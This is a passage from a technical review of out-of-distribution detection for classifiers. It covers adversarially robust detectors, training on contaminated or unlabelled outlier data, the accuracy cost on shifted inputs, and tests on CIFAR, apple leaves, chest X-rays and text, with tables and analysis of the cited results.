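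A successor, *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), combines GOOD's bounds with an earlier method that lowers confidence far from the training data. It reports guarantees with almost no loss in accuracy or in detection of unperturbed outliers, which would remove GOOD's main drawback.

### Stronger attacks on the earlier defences

A perturbation limit of $\epsilon = 1/255$ is very small, and larger perturbations are still hard to see. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) retested existing defences on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 aimed directly at the detection score, and almost every defence did worse than random guessing. Some earlier evaluations had attacked the classifier instead, or had perturbed only the in-distribution images or only the outliers.

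The adversarially trained discriminator (ATD) starts from a network that already classifies perturbed ID images well. A second network, the discriminator, learns to separate the features of ID inputs from those of outliers, while a generator learns to produce outlier features that the discriminator classifies as ID. Training perturbs the ID images and the real surrogate outliers but not the generated features, which are adversarial by construction.

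*RODEO* also changes the surrogate outliers. It finds words close to the ID labels ("nail" for "screw") and adds defective versions such as "broken screw". An image generator then partly erases an ID image with noise and restores it, guided by the new label. The method discards results that still match the ID label, then trains a classifier with an extra outlier class on perturbed versions of both the ID images and the remaining outliers.

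The paper compares the methods at 8/255 with both sides perturbed. The figures are AUROC:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed ID inputs, no outliers | 80.5 | 18.9 | 70.0 | 12.7 |
| ALOE | 97.8 | 5.0 | 79.3 | 24.9 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 69.1 | 87.7 | 54.8 |
| RODEO | 93.2 | 69.5 | 88.1 | 64.7 |

ALOE's 5.0% is far below the 91.26% that Chen and colleagues measured at 1/255. If the comparison kept ALOE's default limit on perturbation size during training, the result shows that protection doesn't extend far beyond the perturbations used in training, not that the objective is wrong. ATD and RODEO are practically tied on CIFAR-10, and RODEO leads by ten points on CIFAR-100. A standard vision transformer reaches 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 95.1% on CIFAR-100 when inputs are unperturbed, but 0.0% on both under attack. Robustness still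 lowers AUROC on unperturbed inputs by between six and seven points.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly tried to reduce that cost. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) builds on a technique with two separate terms, whose balance a designer can adjust. One rewards correct predictions on unperturbed inputs, and the other penalises the difference between predictions before and after perturbation. *HALO* adds a "helper" term, taken from work on classification, that discourages unnecessarily wide margins. Averaged over the datasets of the OpenOOD benchmark, its AUROC exceeds that of the next best method by 3.15 points without an attack and by 5.44 points when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs are perturbed.

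*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds sharpness-aware optimisation to adversarial training. It reports that training on one type of attack also protects against other types.

Robustness may not require a min-max objective at all. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, leave the network unchanged and score many noisy copies of each input. Their detector, ROSS, takes the median score $m$ and the typical deviation from it, $\sigma$. Above a cutoff $c$, set so that 95% of ID inputs exceed it, inputs with stable scores get a bonus:

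$$s=\min(c,m)+\max(0,\,m-c)\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\Big).$$

With $c=0.6$ and $\lambda=0.1$, two inputs with a median of 0.8 and deviations of 0.02 and 0.2 get final scores of 1.8 and 0.9, respectively. Stoica and colleagues report that AUROC under attack is up to 40 points higher than with earlier methods. More noise improves robustness but worsens ordinary detection.

They also argue that ROSS resists gradient-based attacks because it computes its statistics without gradients. That argument is weak on its own, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found that detectors can look robust merely because the attack has no useful gradient to follow, and needed attacks transferred from other models to expose this.

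### Small perturbations and different content

Training on perturbed outliers makes sense when someone has a reason to disguise outliers, for instance to get a forbidden image past a filter, or when the designer must guarantee a result for each input rather than just a good average. In both cases, the surrogate outliers used in training still have to resemble the outliers the opponent perturbs.

That condition is hard to meet when the outliers encountered in use depict different things from the surrogates. The search cannot change what a surrogate depicts, and neither can the adversarial training in the DOE paper's comparison. Even at $\epsilon=8/255$, no pixel value changes by more than about 3% of its range.

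The Gaussian setting in *RODEO* makes the point exactly. Let ID inputs follow $N(0,1)$ and real outliers $N(4,1)$, and train on surrogates with a different mean. If the opponent can move both ID inputs and outliers by up to 0.5, the best robust threshold is still the midpoint between ID inputs and surrogates, just as in ordinary training. The min-max objective therefore changes nothing about the gap. Using the sum of false alarms and misses as the error again:

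| Surrogate mean | Threshold | Error | Error, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.046 | 0.134 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.160 | 0.315 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.692 |

Perturbing only the outliers shifts the threshold towards the ID data by only half of $\epsilon$. Moving it from 4 back to 2 would require an $\epsilon$ of 4, the full distance between the surrogates and the real outliers. For photographs, a perturbation set that large would include ID images.

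In experiments with real images, the content of the surrogates also matters more. RODEO's ablation keeps the adversarial training and changes only the source of the outliers. Each test uses one class or type of image as ID data. Averaged over six datasets, AUROC under attack is 7.1% with Gaussian noise, 36.5% with ImageNet photographs and 65.6% with generated outliers. Most of the generated outliers' advantage over ImageNet photographs comes from datasets that look unlike ImageNet. On head CT scans, AUROC is 1.3% with ImageNet photographs and 68.6% with generated outliers, while on CIFAR-10 it is nearly the same with both (69.3% and 70.2%).

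In one exception, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits, using web images as surrogates, and tested them on handwritten letters. Without any attack, AUROC was 92.7% for OE, 95.9% for ACET and 99.0% for GOOD₁₀₀. The perturbations could change each pixel by up to 0.3, and letters and digits consist of the same few strokes, so the requirement of low confidence over a wide area may well have carried over to letters. With CIFAR-10 photographs and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the order was reversed on unperturbed CIFAR-100 images, with OE performing best.

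## Results with contaminated, shifted and specialised data

Detectors can also fail without an adversary. A designer who gathers surrogate outliers from the web or from a deployed system's inputs will collect some ID inputs too. ID inputs may also look different in deployment than in training, and the task may involve X-rays or diseased leaves instead of everyday photographs. The standard benchmarks mostly omit these conditions.

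### ID inputs among the surrogates

Suppose some of the surrogates collected for a CIFAR-10 classifier are cats. The ID loss trains the network to make confident predictions on cats, while the outlier loss trains it to make uncertain ones. The balance between these two effects depends on the training objective.

Take two classes and $\lambda = 0.5$ again, and a network that separates real outliers from ID inputs perfectly but cannot tell a cat in the surrogate pool from a cat in the ID data. The worst case ranges over all reweightings of the pool. The best solutions assign these top probabilities:

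| Objective | ID inputs | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected risk, pool 10% ID | 0.976 | 0.5 |
| Expected risk, pool 50% ID | 0.900 | 0.5 |
| Worst-case risk | 0.833 | anything from 0.5 to 0.833 |
| Joint regret | 0.928 | 0.5 |

With expected risk, contamination makes the network less confident about ID inputs, but it still ranks them all above the real outliers. (An actual network can do worse, for instance by memorising the mislabelled images.)

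Worst-case risk fails once the network gives real outliers low confidence. Their loss is then close to zero, so the mislabelled cats have the highest loss in the pool, and the maximum depends only on them, whatever their share of the pool. The objective doesn't reward lower confidence on real outliers than on cats, so a useless detector that gives 0.833 to everything scores as well as a perfect one.

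Regret measured on outliers alone has the same flaw, because its subtracted term is zero. Joint regret subtracts 0.329 for a pool of only ID inputs, as it did for the lookalikes. The cats therefore no longer dominate, and any confidence above 0.5 on real outliers raises the largest regret.

Contamination should hurt W-DOE less than it hurts full worst-case training, because W-DOE updates the network on the average loss and uses the worst case only to choose a perturbation. But estimating regret makes that choice more sensitive to contamination than using risk would. Suppose 10% of a batch are ID images with a logit gap of 4 and the rest are outliers with a gap of 1. By the earlier two-class calculation of each surrogate's pull, the ID images account for 54% of the total pull on W-DOE's search, compared with 19% if the search used risk.

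### W-DOE's test with 10% to 50% ID data

Wang and colleagues tested contamination by mixing ID data into the surrogates. They compared W-DOE with OE and with WOODS, a method designed for mixed data, and scored every method with MaxLogit.

The paper's contamination table almost certainly has its CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 labels swapped. With clean surrogates, the paper reports an FPR95 for OE of 6.02% on CIFAR-10 and 35.17% on CIFAR-100. With 10% ID data, the table gives 40.51% for CIFAR-10 and 9.13% for CIFAR-100. If the labels were right, contamination would have cut FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by three quarters. With the labels exchanged, both figures rise moderately, as one would expect. The next table uses the exchanged labels, and its 0% column comes from the five-run averages with clean surrogates.

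| | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-100 (printed as CIFAR-10)** | | | | | | |
| OE | 35.17 | 40.51 | 43.22 | 47.58 | 50.71 | 56.51 |
| WOODS | – | 36.57 | 36.54 | 37.65 | 43.10 | 47.85 |
| W-DOE | 23.55 | 30.82 | 34.82 | 42.16 | 51.81 | 60.87 |
| **CIFAR-10 (printed as CIFAR-100)** | | | | | | |
| OE | 6.02 | 9.13 | 9.52 | 9.48 | 11.35 | 14.73 |
| WOODS | – | 6.74 | 6.87 | 7.43 | 7.91 | 8.31 |
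| W-DOE | 4.77 | 6.03 | 6.56 | 9.17 | 10.23 | 14.00 |

In the first block, W-DOE's lead over OE shrinks at every step, from 11.6 points with clean surrogates to 5.4 points at a 30% ID share. W-DOE then trails OE by 1.1 points at 40% and 4.4 points at 50%. The deficit at 40% could be noise, since W-DOE's results with clean surrogates had a standard deviation of 0.94 points, but the one at 50% is probably real. W-DOE's AUROC is also slightly lower than OE's at both shares. The W-DOE paper states that the method still beats OE as the ID share grows, but this is true only of the second block.

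This is roughly what one would expect if the search were increasingly drawn to mislabelled ID inputs, but the experiment can't prove it because it doesn't record which surrogates drove the search. The comparison with WOODS may matter more to a designer. W-DOE beats WOODS at 10% and 20% in both blocks and loses to it from 30% upwards.

### Methods for mixed data

Julian Katz-Samuels and colleagues introduced WOODS in 2022 for "wild" data, the unlabelled mixture of ID inputs and outliers that a system accumulates in use. The method trains a detector $g$, which calls each input "in" or "out", together with a classifier $f$. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, gives the objective as

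$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{wild}}}\big[\ell_{\text{ood}}(g_\theta(x),\text{in})\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{ID}}}\big[\ell_{\text{ood}}(g_\theta(x),\text{out})\big]\le\alpha, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{ID}}}\big[\ell_{\text{cls}}(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\le\tau.$$

The first line penalises accepting wild inputs. The constraints limit false alarms on known ID data to $\alpha$ and the classification loss to $\tau$.

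The constraint on false alarms replaces labels for the wild data. Suppose half of the wild inputs are ID and $\alpha$ is 5%. The detector has to accept at least 95% of ID inputs, which make up 47.5% of the wild data. Once it has rejected the other 5% of ID inputs, it can reject more of the wild data only by rejecting outliers. In the ideal case, the best detector is therefore the same for any share of ID inputs, provided that the wild data include some outliers. This fits the table above, where WOODS loses 11 points on CIFAR-100 as contamination rises from 10% to 50%, while OE loses 16 and W-DOE loses 30.

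Other methods try to sort the mixture first. SAL (Xuefeng Du and colleagues, 2024) picks out the wild inputs whose loss gradients differ most from the average gradient on ID data, then trains a classifier to separate these candidates from ID inputs.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sort the unlabelled images into three groups instead of two. For CIFAR-10, predictive sample assignment (PSA) works as follows:

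1. Train on labelled ID data for 30 epochs.
2. Compute the score $\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$ for every labelled image. The 90th percentile becomes the upper threshold and the 30th percentile the lower one.
3. In each later epoch, add unlabelled images above the upper threshold to the ID data, with the network's own prediction as the label. Use those below the lower threshold as surrogates, and leave out the rest.
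4. After 200 epochs, train for another 200 on the final selection.

The unlabelled images that look most like in-distribution (ID) inputs therefore become ID training data, whereas a worst-case search would lower the network's confidence on them.

Peng and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet as the unlabelled set, without removing the classes it shares with CIFAR. They also labelled the test images as ID or OOD by content, so a cat from another dataset counts as ID. Under these conditions, OE does worse than training without outliers. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 is 50.53% for OE, 46.03% for training without outliers and 13.06% for PSA. On CIFAR-100, it is 80.06% for OE and 60.37% for PSA.

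The third group helps, since FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rises to 20.49% without it. But filtering too strictly is worse than tolerating some contamination. About 30% of the labelled ID images score below the lower threshold that PSA sets, so the selected surrogates probably include many ID images. Lowering the threshold to the 1st percentile should remove most of these ID images, but FPR95 rises to 34.88%, presumably because too few real outliers remain.

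PSA's lead over its closest competitor, ET-OOD, depends on the detection score. With MSP, ET-OOD has an FPR95 of 22.79% on CIFAR-10, almost ten points worse than PSA. With a score that ET-OOD introduced, the two methods reach 8.53% and 7.60%.

### The cost of outlier exposure when ID inputs look different

OE's poor result on that benchmark may have another cause besides contamination. If every surrogate comes from one dataset and every ID image from another, the network can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the content. It will then assign low confidence to an image from a class it was trained on, such as a cat, if the style is unfamiliar.

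Li and colleagues measured the effect of OE on such inputs directly. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with OE, and averaged over three random seeds. The surrogates were images from 597 ImageNet classes, and $\lambda$ was 0.5. They then measured classification accuracy on three kinds of shifted ID data:

- STL-10, restricted to the nine classes it shares with CIFAR-10.
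- CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes.
- CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions such as blur, snow and JPEG compression.

OE lowered accuracy on shifted inputs by more than 10% and significantly lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It improved detection of most kinds of outlier, but not of MNIST's handwritten digits, which look little like either the ID photographs or the surrogates.

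The objective need not cause this loss of accuracy. In the ideal OE prediction derived earlier, an input's probability $q$ of being ID scales down the differences between classes but never changes which class comes first. However, the margin can become tiny. With ten classes and $q=0.02$, the right class gets 0.118 and the others get 0.098 each, so a small error in the network's output can change the predicted class.

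The choice of surrogates may also have exaggerated the drop in performance. STL-10 and CINIC-10 contain images from ImageNet, as do the surrogates. A network that has learned to assign low confidence to any image in ImageNet's style would do badly on both datasets. But this can't explain a drop on CIFAR-10-C, which consists of altered CIFAR images.

OE does not always reduce accuracy on ordinary ID data. In the DOE paper, networks trained with OE classified CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 slightly more accurately than the original networks did. The DOE paper applied OE after ordinary training had finished, whereas Li and colleagues used it throughout 100 epochs of training, which might explain some of the difference between their results.

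### Whether classifiers answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues present these measurements as part of a broader argument. They argue that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label is right, and that no adjustment of the score will make it indicate whether an input comes from a different distribution. They point to errors in both directions, with in-distribution inputs flagged and out-of-distribution inputs missed.

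Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct. A good classifier should have low confidence in any single label for these photographs, even though they are ID. Logit-based detectors separated them from photographs of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about ID images. Averaged over 14 networks and three outlier sets, MSP had an FPR95 of 66.5%.

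The paper also argues that better estimates of a model's uncertainty about its parameters would not solve the problem. In a Bayesian classifier, this uncertainty disappears as ID data accumulate, but OOD inputs remain just as likely. A classifier trained on cats, for example, is no less likely to encounter a tulip after training on more photographs of cats.

The argument is convincing for classifiers trained only on ID data, but weaker against outlier exposure (OE). Li and colleagues object that an OE model still has only ID classes to choose from, but its ideal prediction also depends on $q$. OE therefore does address the right question, though only relative to the surrogates. MSP then mixes the answer with uncertainty about the class.

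An explicit "outlier" class would avoid the mixing, but it would still depend on the surrogates. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outlier class. It classified bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as outliers, but not hamsters and mice. This is hardly a fair test of outlier training in general, since two narrow classes are about the least diverse surrogates possible. But the underlying objection, the OOD distribution gap, applies to every method that trains on surrogates.

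A more practical defence is that a score can measure the wrong quantity and still rank inputs usefully. MSP's AUROC on ordinary CIFAR-10 benchmarks is around 90%. Whether that is good enough depends on the outliers, because the failures above show that a score with a high average can still fail on whole categories of them.

### What worst-case training would do to shifted ID inputs

A worst-case objective could easily make this cost larger. Shifted ID inputs often lie between the training images and the surrogates, which is also where a Wasserstein ball around the surrogates expands. Take ID inputs from $N(0,1)$, shifted ID inputs from $N(1,1)$ and surrogates from $N(4,1)$, and put the threshold halfway between ID inputs and surrogates:

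| Movement of every surrogate towards the ID data | Threshold | ID inputs flagged | Shifted ID inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 15.9% | 50.0% |

Joint regret would not necessarily prevent this, because its ID term covers only the ID distribution used in training. The designer would have to include shifted images in that term. SCONE, a 2023 extension of WOODS, goes some way towards this by including shifted ID inputs in the wild data and adding a margin to keep the detector from rejecting them.

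On the other hand, DOE and W-DOE perturb the network's weights, and training with perturbed weights can make a classifier more robust in general, so the sign of the effect can't be determined from theory alone. It can't be determined from the accuracy comparisons between OE and DOE described earlier either, because they used ordinary ID test images. Even without a shift, DOE was about six points less accurate than OE on ImageNet-200 in the *AOE* comparison, which is a reason for caution. The missing experiment is a simple repeat of Li and colleagues' test on networks trained with OE, DOE, W-DOE and DAL from the same starting point and with the same surrogates.

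### Apple leaves

Shah tested training with outliers on photographs of apple leaves, which a classifier sorts into healthy leaves and four diseases. The dataset has 15,675 images. The surrogates were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a collection of objects outside the thousand standard ImageNet classes, and the test outliers were cars, textures and flowers. All networks started from weights trained on ImageNet. The figures for outliers are AUROC, and balanced accuracy gives each class equal weight:

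| Training | Balanced accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, scored with MSP | 93.4 | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Separate yes/no output per class, no outliers | 94.2 | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Explicit outlier class | 94.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| OE | 93.6 | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 92.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| WOODS | 91.6 | 77.7 | 87.4 | 76.2 |

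The explicit outlier class performs nearly perfectly. Shah treats it as an approximate upper bound and leaves it out of the comparison because it needs labelled outliers from the start. This exclusion seems unjustified, since OE and energy fine-tuning use the same 1,600 labelled surrogates and none of the three methods is trained on the test outliers.

The result doesn't show that an outlier class is generally better than OE. The two networks also differed in their starting weights, learning rate and classification loss, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found little difference between the two approaches when they trained both in the same way. The task is also relatively easy, because almost any varied set of photographs can be used to train a network to distinguish close-ups of apple leaves from other images. Leaves of other crops or an unknown apple disease would be harder to detect, but the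 evaluation included neither.

OE was also difficult to train on so little data. Training from scratch did not converge reliably, and a large outlier weight combined with a high learning rate lowered the network's confidence on ID leaves as well as on outliers. Fine-tuning an already trained classifier at a low learning rate solved both problems.

WOODS needed even more careful tuning. With the initial settings, the weight on violated constraints grew past 20 and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Shah stabilised training by capping that weight at 5, lowering the update rate of the constraint multipliers from 0.1 to 0.001, and raising the permitted false alarm rate from 5% to 10%. The wild data for WOODS was about half ID leaves, whereas OE had clean surrogates, so the table doesn't show which method would do better on the same mixture. Replacing softmax with separate yes/no outputs beat WOODS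 on flowers without using any outliers. These results come from small tuning sweeps on one dataset, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

### Chest X-rays and text

Wang and colleagues tested W-DOE on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. In the first setting, the ID classes are an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung, and the outliers are fractures. In the second, the ID classes are lung opacity and fluid around the lungs, and the outliers are fractures and pneumonia. The surrogates are X-rays with other findings. W-DOE performed best in both settings, but most of the methods performed poorly. Wang and colleagues plot these results without discussing the size of W-DOE's lead.

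The experiment's design may explain the poor performance. Pneumonia usually appears on an X-ray as an opacity, so in the second setting an outlier can also be a correct example of an ID class. Some of the surrogate findings also overlap with lung opacity, which contaminates the surrogates too. This overlap makes much of the loss irreducible. Joint regret should differ most from risk under these conditions, but W-DOE's version of regret cannot separate irreducible loss from the rest.

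For text, Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The four logit-based scores had an FPR95 of 95.0% to 95.7% on SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. SNLI uses the same three labels, so under the definition of an outlier used here it is a covariate shift, and a good classifier should accept its examples. Li and colleagues instead count the result as a failure to detect outliers. The FPR95 of 82.6% to 88.4% on QNLI, a dataset of questions paired with sentences that may answer them, is better evidence of such a failure.

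BART wasn't trained on outliers, so this experiment doesn't compare the objectives. Hendrycks and colleagues found a gain when they used Wikipedia sentences as surrogates. That result remains more relevant, though it concerns a small movie-review classifier and only average loss.

### Conditions for each objective

Expected risk is a reasonable choice when the surrogates are varied and nearly free of ID inputs, particularly for a narrow task such as the apple-leaf one. If the ID inputs will change in appearance, the designer should also test accuracy on shifted images before adopting OE.

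W-DOE's worst-case search needs cleaner surrogates than OE does. In the CIFAR results, W-DOE is the best of the three methods up to about 20% contamination, and WOODS is better from 30%. By labelling 200 randomly chosen surrogates by hand, a designer can estimate a contamination rate of 10% to within about four percentage points.

None of these studies compares regret with risk while keeping everything else fixed. The argument for regret under contamination therefore depends on the joint-regret calculation, which assumes that a network can perfectly separate ID inputs from real outliers.
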